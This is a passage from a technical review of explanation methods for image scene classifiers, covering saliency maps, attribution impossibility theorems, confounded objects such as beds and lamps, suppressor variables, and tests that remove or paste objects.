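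A network's maps can have a common part even if nobody has tampered with the network. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that nothing in training makes a classifier relate common shifts to image features in any systematic way. With the standard training loss, each step of plain gradient descent changes a unit's weights for the different categories by amounts that add up to zero. The average weight therefore keeps its random starting value unless training includes a penalty on large weights, which pulls the average towards zero. Many training procedures include this penalty, so the common part may often be small. But it doesn't always vanish, because in the 2021 paper, changing an image's brightness shifted the scores of a network trained to resist small perturbations.

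It is puzzling that saliency maps look sensible if scores can contain an arbitrary term shared by all categories. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suggest that a trained network's scores also reflect how typical an image is of each category. Their experiments with small photographs support this, because training that brought the scores closer to a measure of typicality made gradient maps more structured and explanatory, and training that did the opposite made them worse. This resembles Greene's distinction between frequency and diagnosticity in scenes. A map of the "dining room" score alone may highlight a wall merely because walls are common in dining rooms.

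All this applies to networks that label a scene by comparing category scores. If a system instead labels a photograph "kitchen" whenever the kitchen score exceeds 3, the shift in the table changes its answer, since the score rises from 2 to 6. The SUN ranking is an intermediate case because Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each category. Training therefore did determine each set of weights, but the choice among the ten categories still depended only on differences between scores.

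Oh and Noh's solution uses this exception. They add a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each category. They compute the maps from this layer, while the original layer still chooses the label. To test the maps, they multiplied each photograph by its map and measured how much the network's confidence in the predicted category fell. For CAMs of a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds, the average drop shrank from 44.2% to 13.9%, but for VGG-16 on photographs of cars it grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. The new layer also has its own weights, so its maps explain a classifier that did not choose the label.

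### Mapping the difference between two categories

Subtracting one category's map from another's removes the common part without any retraining:

D(a, b, i) = M(a, i) − M(b, i).

In the example, the difference map between "dining room" and "kitchen" is (2, 0) before and after the shift, so the table ranks first both times. The map's values add up to the gap between the two scores. This gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the network's probabilities determine it. A gap of 2 makes "dining room" e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "kitchen".

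The subtraction has to come before any step that discards negative values. In the version that hid the table, clipping negative values to zero turns both maps, (−1, 1) and (−3, 1), into (0, 1), so their difference is zero everywhere. Subtracting first gives the correct difference, (2, 0).

Computing gradients from a probability makes a similar comparison automatically:

∂p(c)/∂f = p(c) · [∂s(c)/∂f − Σⱼ p(j) · ∂s(j)/∂f].

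The bracket compares category c with an average of all categories, weighted by their probabilities. This is why Lerma and Lucas's altered network kept its original maps when they computed the maps from probabilities. The usual objection, that a probability also depends on the other categories' scores, matters less when the question is why the network chose one label over another. But the gradient is close to zero when the network is almost certain. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) cite the resulting numerical problems as a reason that most methods start from scores, in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*.

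A difference map depends on the category chosen for comparison. If the network also has a category "conference room" with a map of (3, 0), subtracting that map from the one for "dining room" gives (0, 1), which ranks the wall highest. With 365 scene categories, "dining room" has 364 difference maps. Subtracting the average of all categories gives a single map, but using the average is a convention.

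Subtraction also removes objects that support both categories. The table gets zero in the comparison with "conference room", even if it rules out "bathroom". Walter and colleagues address this by applying softmax to the map values of several categories at each pixel. They keep the pixel for a category only if that category's share is at least 0.01 above an equal split, then multiply the surviving values by that share. If a table is equally strong evidence for two categories out of three, each of the two gets a share of about one half, which is above one third, so the table stays in both maps.

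They tested the method on grids of four unrelated ImageNet photographs. The share of the map in the correct quarter rose from 72% to 91% for Grad-CAM and from 35% to 89% for Guided Backpropagation. The gains were much smaller on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. There, the share on the correct object rose from 15% to 18% and from 15% to 22%, respectively. Scene classifiers are used on photographs more like COCO's, whose objects belong together. The method also removes only some of the common part, because the surviving values still come from the original map.

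Neither kind of comparison corrects values that lie over the wrong object. Both use only the activations from the original photograph, so they don't show what those activations would be if the table were removed.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large group of methods can't reliably predict how a network responds to changed inputs. These methods give each feature of an input a number, called its attribution. For images, the features are usually pixels, but they could also be objects. The methods compare the input with a baseline, which may be a single input, such as a black image, or a collection of inputs, such as the training set.

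The theorems apply to methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output on the baseline:

Σⱼ φ(j) = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

An attribution method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If the model's output is a sum of functions that each take one feature, the method must give each feature the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

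Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies that average by the total change in the feature. Its completeness requires a sufficiently smooth model, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy, likewise lists completeness and linearity as properties that hold under stated assumptions. SHAP switches features from their baseline to their actual values in every possible order and averages the change in output when each feature switches.

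Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of attributions as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know, for example, whether the score rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule to choose between the two hypotheses, possibly with an element of chance. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second hypothesis. A perfect rule has a sum of 2 and a coin toss a sum of 1. The main theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

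specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Suppose both models use only one feature, the contrast x of a table, where 0 is invisible and 1 is as photographed, and the baseline is 0. The user wants to know how the score changes between 0.8 and 1.2. In that range, model A's score is 5 + (x − 1), which rises with contrast, and model B's is 5 − (x − 1), which falls. A straight line can connect each model's score at 0.8 (4.8 for A and 5.2 for B) to a score of 3 at x = 0. Completeness means the table's attribution equals f(1) − f(0), where f is the model's score, so it is 5 − 3 = 2 for both models.

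A rule that uses only this attribution must choose "falls" with the same probability r for both models. It is right about A with probability 1 − r and about B with probability r, and these add up to 1. The worst-case probabilities of being right over all models can't be higher than these two. For other baselines, the proof changes the slope of the line outside the range until the average output has the required value. Conversely, if A's line ends at 6 instead of 3, the attribution changes from 2 to −1, although A responds to small changes exactly as before.

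This construction works only if part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. The class of models must also include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks can compute such functions, but linear models can't, and most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly.

In the example, the attribution of 2 is exactly how much the score falls if the table disappears, because the baseline is a photograph without the table. This stops being true when objects interact. Suppose b and n measure how visible a bed and a nightstand are, from 0 to 1. One network's score for "bedroom" is b + n − bn, which is high if either object is visible, and another's is bn, which is high only if both are.

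| | Either object is enough | Both objects are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Score with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution to the bed (Integrated Gradients or SHAP) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution to the nightstand (same methods) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score without the bed | 1 | 0 |

The attributions are identical, but removing the bed has no effect on the first network and reduces the second network's score to zero.

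### Whether the theorems cover a CAM

If the features are the activations in the grid cells, the model is only the last step of the network, a weighted sum. A CAM is an exact sum, so it is complete and linear for this model with a baseline of zero activations. The impossibility result still doesn't apply, because a weighted sum is far too simple to meet the richness condition. Here the map perfectly predicts changes in the class score. If a researcher sets all activations to zero in a cell where the map is 3, the score falls by 3.

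If the features are pixels, the CAM is not linear. Suppose a network has a single cell whose receptive field covers two pixels, and its score is x₁ + 2x₂. With both pixels at 1 and a baseline of 0, a complete and linear method must give the pixels 1 and 2. The CAM has only one value, 3, and enlarging it gives both pixels the same value. The theorems therefore don't cover a CAM over pixels, but this is not an advantage, because the CAM fails on a simple sum that Integrated Gradients and SHAP get right.

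A CAM doesn't determine how a network responds to an edited scene, because it depends only on the output weights and the activations in one photograph. Suppose two networks have the same output weights and differ only in how their earlier layers compute one unit's activation in some cell. In the first network, the activation is 1 if either the bed or the other object is visible. In the second, it is 1 only if both are. Otherwise it is 0. When both objects are visible, the two CAMs are identical. If only the bed is removed, the activation stays at 1 in the first network but falls to 0 in the second. The original CAM can't predict this difference because it doesn't describe the earlier layers. A difference map has the same limitation.

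An object ranking draws on many photographs, and some may show a bed without a nightstand. Maps of those photographs could reveal the difference between the two networks. But if the two objects always appear together in the dataset, adding more photographs from it won't help.

### Limiting the class of networks

The theorems cover every function a network could compute, but training may produce only fairly simple ones. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how simple a function must be for an explanation of it to be informative. They start with the set of functions the model might be, given its output for one input and what is already known about it. An explanation is informative if it rules out enough of these functions that the remaining set is less able to fit random labels.

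By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any gradient at one point and bend away immediately afterwards. They become informative if there are limits on how large they are and how fast they change. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative if their depth is limited. Gradients are also uninformative about functions that are only roughly linear. Such a function can stay very close to a straight line and still have tiny, steep ripples, so you can't infer the slope of the line from the gradient at one point.

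A developer can also supplement the explanation with a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. The gradient is then informative even for functions whose gradients are limited in size but may change abruptly outside that distance.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex functions one input at a time can't work, but they prove this only for particular methods and present the general claim as a conjecture. They also work with tabular data and leave the consequences for images to future research. Even their positive results guarantee little, because they count an explanation as informative however little it narrows down what the function could be.

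Experiments can show whether trained networks are simple enough in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets, including three of small images. They changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict either the direction of the effect or whether it was unusually large. On images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and three simpler methods were all close to random guessing. On tabular data, the simpler methods were sometimes much better than guessing.

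These results are evidence against the idea that training solves the problem, but a single pixel is a very different feature from a bed, and the experiments included no CAMs. Durrieu and colleagues found that covering high-saliency areas lowered a classifier's accuracy more than covering random areas did. A trained network's map can therefore contain some information about how the network treats edited images, though no theorem guarantees this for a new network or a particular object.

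*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends the negative results to rankings. It claims to prove that no ranking from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry almost the same information. The core proof assumes that equally good models can rank such features differently. The experiments use models built from decision trees, but Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect in a network whose maps changed when they retrained it. To avoid the problem, the preprint proposes averaging over many models. The average describes what such models tend to use, so a researcher who has to explain one particular scene classifier still lacks a ranking for it.

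### Asking a smaller question

Another way around the theorems is to predict only the effect of a very small change to one feature. The plain gradient gives this effect almost exactly, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can succeed where complete and linear methods fail. In their proof, they choose the size of the change separately for each model. If the size is fixed in advance, a score that curves sharply enough can have a gradient of zero and still change noticeably, so Günther and colleagues need a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

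Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common explanation methods, including gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, all approximate the model with a simpler function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood of inputs over which they fit the model and in how they measure errors. For predicting how the network treats a scene with an object removed, the relevant neighbourhood is scenes with objects missing. A method that fits the network's behaviour on slightly noisier copies of a photograph does not show how the network would respond to a larger change, such as removing a bed.

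### Querying the network

Researchers can avoid the problem by running the network on the changed images. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. An output that changes noticeably at one point must then also change at nearby points, so random sampling will eventually detect the effect. Without the limit, the effect could occur only in a range so narrow that the samples miss it.

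The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This test would be impractical for all 50,176 pixels of a standard 224 × 224 image, but an image contains far fewer objects than pixels. In a photograph with 20 annotated objects, removing each one alone takes 20 edited images, removing every pair takes another 190, and trying every combination takes about a million. If either a bed or a nightstand is enough for the network, removing objects one at a time would not show that it uses the bed, but removing the pair would.

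Outsiders who can't choose their own edits have a harder task. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who collect a provider's decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent, and proves bounds on how many queries this requires.

A common shift also affects scores after an edit, so the choice of what to measure matters here too. In the table-and-wall example, suppose that removing the wall sets its unit's activations to zero and changes nothing else. The "dining room" score then falls by 1 in the original network and by 5 in the shifted one, although the two networks give identical answers. The gap to "kitchen" stays at 2 in both. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy when testing saliency maps by deleting pixels. The same applies to removing objects, which directly tests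 whether a network uses them. Using a saliency map to choose which objects to remove first can still save work.

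## Can the ranking separate an object that is used from one that is merely present?

Bedside lamps usually appear in the same photographs as beds. If an object ranking for "bedroom" lists both, the network may use the bed, the lamp, both, or something else common to such rooms. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because data identify a rule only if a different rule would have produced different data.

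### Two rules that fit the same photographs

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, of which 500 show bedrooms. Of the bedrooms, 480 contain both a bed and a lamp, 10 contain a bed but no lamp, and 10 contain a lamp but no bed. No other image contains either object. One network follows the rule "bed means bedroom", and another follows the rule "lamp means bedroom". Each misclassifies only the ten bedrooms that lack its object, so both are 99% accurate. The two objects have the same frequency in bedrooms (0.98) and the same diagnosticity (1), and their correlation across all images is 0.96.

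Now suppose the lamp is so close to the bed that the highlighted region covers both objects in all 480 images, whichever rule the network follows. This result is equally likely under both rules, so it gives no reason to favour either. Adding 10,000 similar photographs would not help, because the count for each object would rise to 10,480.

The rules give different answers for the remaining 20 bedrooms. These bedrooms also distinguish two further rules, one that requires either object and one that requires both.

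| Rule for "bedroom" | Both objects (480) | Only a bed (10) | Only a lamp (10) | Neither (500) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | yes | yes | no | no | 99% |
| Lamp | yes | no | yes | no | 99% |
| Either object | yes | yes | yes | no | 100% |
| Both objects | yes | no | no | no | 98% |

If the network follows one of these rules exactly, one photograph with only a bed and one with only a lamp are enough to find out which. Real networks are less consistent. If a network departs from its rule on 10% of images, each answer that fits the bed rule but not the lamp rule multiplies the odds in favour of the bed rule by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so three such answers multiply them by 729.

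An ordinary object ranking loses this information because it pools the 20 images with the 480. If the map covers whichever of the two objects is present, the bed and the lamp each overlap it in 490 images, so they still tie. Training doesn't settle which of the four rules the network uses either. The most and least accurate rules differ on only 20 images in 1,000, so training only weakly favours the more accurate one.

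### How an unused object gets into the ranking

Large and frequent objects overlap highlighted regions by chance. Suppose a wall fills 40 of an image's 100 cells and a lamp fills five. If a map highlights three cells at random, the chance that at least one lies on the wall is 79%, compared with 14% for the lamp. Over many photographs, a rule that counts any overlap would rank the wall far above the lamp, even though the highlighted cells were chosen at random.

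Wide receptive fields, which cause the lamp problem, are another reason neighbouring objects share high values. Laying each map over a different photograph checks for chance overlap but doesn't expose this error, because the lamp beside the bed overlaps the map from its own photograph more than one from another photograph, just as an object the classifier uses would.

The network may also detect a combination of objects. A unit could respond to a lamp above the edge of a mattress but to neither object alone. Both objects then belong in the ranking, but a reader would wrongly expect a lamp in a kitchen to raise the score for "bedroom".

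Finally, a hidden common cause can affect both the objects in a picture and the score. Suppose a network responds only to the distortion of a wide-angle lens, and gives wide-angle pictures a score of 10 and all others 4. Estate agents like wide-angle lenses and tidy rooms with lamps, so 80% of the pictures with a lamp are wide-angle, compared with 20% of those without. The average score is 8.8 with a lamp and 5.2 without, although the network ignores lamps. Object annotations wouldn't reveal the cause, because the lens isn't an object in the picture.

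In real datasets, viewpoint varies with the objects present. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) note in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* that training photographs of skateboards usually include a person and are taken from similar angles. The few photographs of skateboards alone are taken from more varied angles. If a network fails on those few, the cause may be the absence of a person, the unusual angle, or both.

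In the two-rule dataset, the scene category is the common cause. Beds and lamps have a correlation of 0.96 only because both are common in bedrooms and absent elsewhere. If they were distributed independently among the 500 bedrooms, about 480.2 bedrooms would contain both, which is almost exactly the actual number. Carpets, curtains or soft lighting could be correlated with beds in the same way, so there are many more than four possible rules.

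### Objects that cancel noise

A network can also give weight to something unrelated to the category. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a brain recording with two channels. The first contains a signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1. The second channel is a suppressor variable, which improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable but carries no information about the answer itself.

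A window could play this part in a scene classifier. Let s be 1 for bedrooms and −1 for other rooms, and let d be 2 by day and −2 at night, with day and night equally common in both kinds of room. The network measures x₁ = s + d, the light in the corner where a bedside lamp would be, and x₂ = d, the light at the window.

| Photograph | Corner, x₁ | Window, x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom by day | 3 | 2 | 1 |
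| Bedroom at night | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Other room by day | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Other room at night | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A cut-off on x₁ alone classifies at most three of the four photographs correctly, and x₂ alone is no better than guessing, but the difference between them classifies all four correctly. For the bedroom at night, a saliency map that multiplies each feature by its weight gives the corner −1 and the window +2. The window therefore ranks first for that photograph, even though windows are equally dark at night in every kind of room.

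The suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the correlation with the correct answer is 0.83 for the first channel and 0.04 for the second. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

Whether highlighting the window is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. Changing only the light at the window changes the score, so the network uses the window, and a description of its decision rule has to include it. It would be a mistake to infer that dark windows are a sign of bedrooms. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) takes "use" in a narrower sense, arguing that a model may give a feature high importance without "using" it for prediction, because the model may only be removing that feature's influence from other variables.

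Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, likewise call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the correct label. They worked out what common explanation methods do with two features whose noise is correlated, when only the first carries information about the label. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best classifier's weights are in the ratio

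w₂ ÷ w₁ = −c · s₁ ÷ s₂,

so the suppressor has no weight only when the correlation is zero. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all gave the suppressor some importance. So did LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers near one input, and tests that delete a feature or shuffle its values.

Several other methods gave the suppressor exactly zero. One is the activation pattern from Haufe and colleagues, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output. In the window example, the output is s, which has a covariance of 1 with the corner's light and 0 with the window's. These methods succeed because they use the statistics of the data as well as the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models by first making a linear approximation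 of the model near one input. On a synthetic benchmark, this method gave suppressors less false credit than the alternatives did.

The same property makes activation patterns unsuitable for separating the bed from the lamp. If a network follows the bed rule exactly, its output has a correlation of 1 with the bed and 0.96 with the lamp, so the unused lamp gets almost full credit. Gradients and deletion tests can avoid this error but give credit to suppressors. A researcher therefore has to decide whether the ranking should describe how much the network depends on an object or how strongly the object is associated with the network's answers.

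### How much classifiers depend on context

Experiments show that object classifiers learn to rely on other objects that usually appear with the one being classified. Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday photographs with 171 labelled classes. For each class, they identified the companion object whose absence lowered the network's confidence most, and kept the 20 most affected pairs. They then tested the network separately on photographs with and without the companion. The table gives the average precision for some of the pairs.

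| Object | Usual companion | With companion | Without companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | Person | 91.5% | 2.8% |
| Skateboard | Person | 91.3% | 14.8% |
| Keyboard | Mouse | 85.0% | 44.6% |
| Car | Road | 79.7% | 36.7% |
| Microwave | Oven | 60.9% | 35.3% |
| Toaster | Ceiling | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Average of all 20 pairs | | 66.2% | 24.5% |

The training data contained 2,209 images of skis with a person and only 29 without a person, so the network had little opportunity to learn what skis look like alone.

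These 20 pairs are the worst cases, and the gap overstates the effect of the companion itself. Skis without a skier may be smaller or seen from an odd angle, and average precision tends to be lower when there are few true examples to find. But at least part of the original failure came from what the network had learned. When Singh and colleagues reserved half of the network's final features for objects without their companions, precision for skis alone rose from 2.8% to 27.0% on the same test photographs, and precision for skis with a person hardly changed.

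A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), found similar gaps for attributes of animals. Precision for "white" was 86.3% with its companion, "ground", and 27.5% without it, close to the original 85.8% and 24.8%. The benefit of the modified training was less reliable. For "tree" without its companion, "tail", the modified training raised precision from 36.5% to 55.0% in the original study, but precision fell from 42.7% to 41.1% in the replication.

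*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested two vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on whole scenes and on single objects with the background masked. With only the object visible, LLaVA's accuracy at naming the scene fell from 96.2% to 58.6%, and InternVL's from 97.0% to 53.4%. When any scene that suited the object counted as correct, the models reached about 85%. One object is therefore often enough for these models to name a plausible scene, but this doesn't show that they rely on that object when the rest of the scene is visible.

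The scene can also help or hinder recognition of the object, and the size and direction of this effect depend on the model and on how well the object fits the scene. In the same study, LLaVA named 62% of objects correctly in the full scene and 71% with the background masked, while InternVL fell from 91% to 76% when the background was masked. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that context helped several such models identify objects that suited the scene but hindered them with objects that didn't.

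### Whether the maps reveal this dependence

Singh and colleagues also tried to correct the problem with CAMs, by retraining the network with a penalty whenever an object's map overlapped its companion's. In their example photographs, the CAM for "skateboard" moved from the person to the skateboard. Yet average precision on images without the companion rose only from 24.5% to 26.4%. For skis it reached 7.0%, compared with 91.3% when a person was present. These figures suggest that moving a map onto the right object may do little to reduce the network's dependence on the companion.

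Conversely, maps can highlight something whether or not the network has learned to rely on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same dataset. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They measured performance as the probability that a random dog photograph gets a higher score for "dog" than a random cat photograph.

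The first group of networks clearly relied on the watermark. They scored 92.3% on test photographs marked in the same way, but 79.0% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored between 88.6% and 89.2% regardless of how the test photographs were marked. An accurate ranking should therefore put the watermark much higher for the first group than for the second.

Clark and colleagues applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of relevance propagation, to photographs with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been linked to the category during training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

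The result casts doubt on a well-known success of saliency maps. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and they took this as a sign that the network relied on the watermark. Clark and colleagues found that the same method, with the same settings, also highlights watermarks that carry no information about the category.

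Some of that importance may be justified. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training dropped from 89.8% on clean photographs to 84.7% when most of the dogs and few of the cats had one, so the watermark did affect their scores. The study also used absolute values, which combine evidence for and against a category, and didn't test CAM or Grad-CAM. A sharp-edged watermark is also more conspicuous than many objects in a room. Still, an object ranking based on these five methods could easily favour patterned curtains over a plain bed.

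### Controls that need no image editing

Researchers can rule out some of these errors using the photographs they already have. The simplest control compares an object's overlap with its base rate, the overlap expected from its size, position and frequency alone. This removes walls that overlap the region by chance. It can't separate the bed from the lamp in the two-rule dataset, because both appear equally often and both overlap the map far more often than expected by chance.

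A better test compares photographs in which the objects occur apart. Singh and colleagues used the ratio

bias(b, z) = average probability of b when z is present ÷ average probability of b when z is absent,

where both averages cover only images that contain b. For skis and people, the ratio was 2.28. To adapt it to scenes, b would be the category "bedroom" and z the lamp, and both averages would cover bedrooms with the same other objects. Unlike an overlap count, this uses the network's answers, so it doesn't depend on any saliency map.

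The ratio can become very large when the lower average is close to zero. It was 339 for baseball gloves and people, so the average probability without a person was below 0.3%. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. Toasters had a ratio of 3.7 with ceilings, yet the network's average precision for toasters was slightly lower with a ceiling than without.

Small samples also make the comparison difficult. If the probability of "bedroom" varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the averages of two groups of ten has a standard error of about 0.13, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.7 but not one of 0.1. Bedroom photographs without a bed are also unusual. They may be close-ups or show a room under renovation, so something other than the missing bed may have lowered the score.

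Matching can control only for differences that the researcher has recorded, such as the lens in the wide-angle example. Among wide-angle pictures, the average score is 10 with or without a lamp, and among the others it is 4 with or without one, so the apparent effect of 3.6 points disappears. Exact matches on every object are hard to find because most rooms contain many objects. A researcher would therefore match on a few likely causes, such as room size, viewpoint and brightness, and any other cause could still explain the result.

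Regression uses all the photographs at once by fitting a formula such as

score = a + b₁ · bed + b₂ · lamp,

where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The outcome should be a probability or the gap between two class scores, because a raw score can contain an arbitrary shift. In the two-rule dataset, the 980 images with both objects or neither determine a and the sum b₁ + b₂, but they don't show how to divide that sum. Only the other 20 images do. A correlation of 0.96 between the objects makes each coefficient about as uncertain as it would be with 78 images and uncorrelated objects.

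The formula also assumes that the objects' effects are additive. The fitted coefficients are both about 0.5 whether the network answers "bedroom" when either object is present or only when both are. A term for the product bed · lamp would distinguish the two rules, again using only the 20 images. With 100 objects there are 4,950 possible pairs, and most datasets contain too few examples of the rarer pairs.

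Regressions on real networks give unstable lists of objects. *ELUDE* explains the category "jail cell" with a grille door, bar, painting, sink, bed and sky, while Interpretable Basis Decomposition explains it with a cage, toilet, grille door, vent, ticket window and water tank. Ramaswamy and colleagues drew both lists from the same vocabulary of 660 objects and parts, but only the grille door appears in both. The lists also depend on the probe dataset. For example, ADE20K and Pascal give different lists for "bedroom".

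Even a regression on object detectors inside the network would not fully separate an object from its surroundings. In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect 32 objects from the features of one scene network, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal. The classifiers detected the objects fairly well, but the two sets of weights for the same object had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Each classifier may have learned partly to detect things that often appear with the object in its own dataset, although there can also be several good ways to detect the same object from a layer with hundreds of units.

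### Why a ranking headed by "bed" is convincing

"Bed" could easily top the ranking for a bedroom classifier that uses something else, because beds are large, common in bedrooms and surrounded by other typical objects. The ranking still seems to confirm that the method works, because people expect a bedroom classifier to use beds. Suppose "bed" comes first 95% of the time when a network uses beds and 85% of the time when it doesn't. A researcher who was 80% sure that the network uses beds should be only 82% sure after seeing the ranking.

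Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and neglect evidence against it. Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, give the example of a clinician who sees a map highlight fat in the liver and concludes that the model has learned to recognise fatty liver. They say research on this bias in people who use explanations is scarce, but they cite two studies that found it. Those studies concerned risk assessment and real estate, not object rankings.

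The bias can also affect which methods researchers choose. Wilming and colleagues warn that false beliefs may pass back and forth between developers and users of explanation methods. A developer might keep a method that ranks beds first because that result looks right, and a user might then cite the ranking as evidence that networks use beds. Researchers would probably check a ranking headed by "curtain" for errors more carefully than one headed by "bed".

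Cinà and colleagues propose stating a hypothesis first and then scoring it. A researcher picks one map as a reference, states what it seems to show, such as "the map highlights the bed", and collects all the images with similar maps and all those that fit the statement. Precision is the share of images with similar maps that also fit the statement, and recall is the share of images fitting the statement that also have similar maps. If 40 images have similar maps, 60 contain a bed, and 30 do both, precision is 75% and recall is 50%.

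An object with a high score may still only accompany the one the classifier uses. In the two-rule dataset, suppose the maps similar to the reference are exactly those of the 490 images with a bed. The bed hypothesis then has a precision and recall of 100%. The lamp hypothesis, "the map highlights the lamp", is scored by whether the image contains a lamp. It reaches 98% on both measures, because 480 of those 490 images also contain a lamp. A researcher who tested only the bed hypothesis wouldn't learn that the lamp hypothesis did almost as well.

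## What do removing and adding objects show?

A photograph of a bedroom with a bed but no lamp can help show whether the network relies on the bed or the lamp, but most datasets contain few such photographs. Researchers can make their own by editing photographs that show both objects. Editing also keeps the viewpoint, the lighting and the other furniture the same, whereas photographs of two different rooms usually differ in all of these. But every edit puts something in the object's place, and the network may respond to the replacement.

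### Necessity, sufficiency and transfer

Removing the bed from a bedroom photograph tests whether the bed is necessary there, meaning that the network stops predicting "bedroom" without it. Erasing everything else tests whether the bed is sufficient for that prediction. Pasting the bed into a scene that suits a different category tests transfer, which is whether the bed can shift the prediction towards "bedroom" there.

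The tests can give different results for the same network. Suppose a photograph shows only a bed and a lamp against a blank wall, and the network follows one of the four rules from the two-rule dataset. The office in the last column has no lamp.

| Rule for "bedroom" | Remove the bed | Keep only the bed | Paste the bed into an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | label lost | label kept | becomes "bedroom" |
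| Lamp | label kept | label lost | no change |
| Either object | label kept | label kept | becomes "bedroom" |
| Both objects | label lost | label lost | no change |

Together, removing the bed and isolating it are enough to identify the rule, because no two rows match in both columns. Removal alone can't distinguish the lamp rule from the rule that accepts either object.

Pasting a bed into an office gives no more information here than showing the bed alone, but only because these four rules ignore desks. A real office contains evidence for "office", so a bed that is enough to determine the label on a blank background may not change the office's label. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores beds. The gap between the two class scores is more informative, since the bed may narrow it without changing the label.

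### When either object is enough

Suppose the score for "bedroom" is 3 points above the highest other score when a photograph shows a bed, a lamp or both, and 2 points below it when the photograph shows neither. If a photograph shows both, removing either one leaves the gap at 3, so a researcher who removes one object at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both lowers the gap to −2 and changes the label.

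Shapley values, which SHAP computes or estimates, would split this 5-point change equally between the bed and the lamp. The split would be the same if the network needed both objects, as in the example of the bed and the nightstand.

The two cases differ in the interaction between the objects,

I = v(both) − v(bed) − v(lamp) + v(neither),

where v is the gap with only the named objects present. When either object is enough, I = 3 − 3 − 3 + (−2) = −5. When the network needs both, I = 3 − (−2) − (−2) + (−2) = 5. If the objects simply add their effects, I is zero. Computing it takes the original photograph and three edited copies, so it is cheap for a pair that a researcher already suspects.

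Removing objects in pairs is not always enough. If a nightstand is a third alternative, removing any two of the three objects does not change the label. A bedroom could contain many such alternatives, and the more it contains, the less removing just one reveals.

### Removing objects until the label is lost

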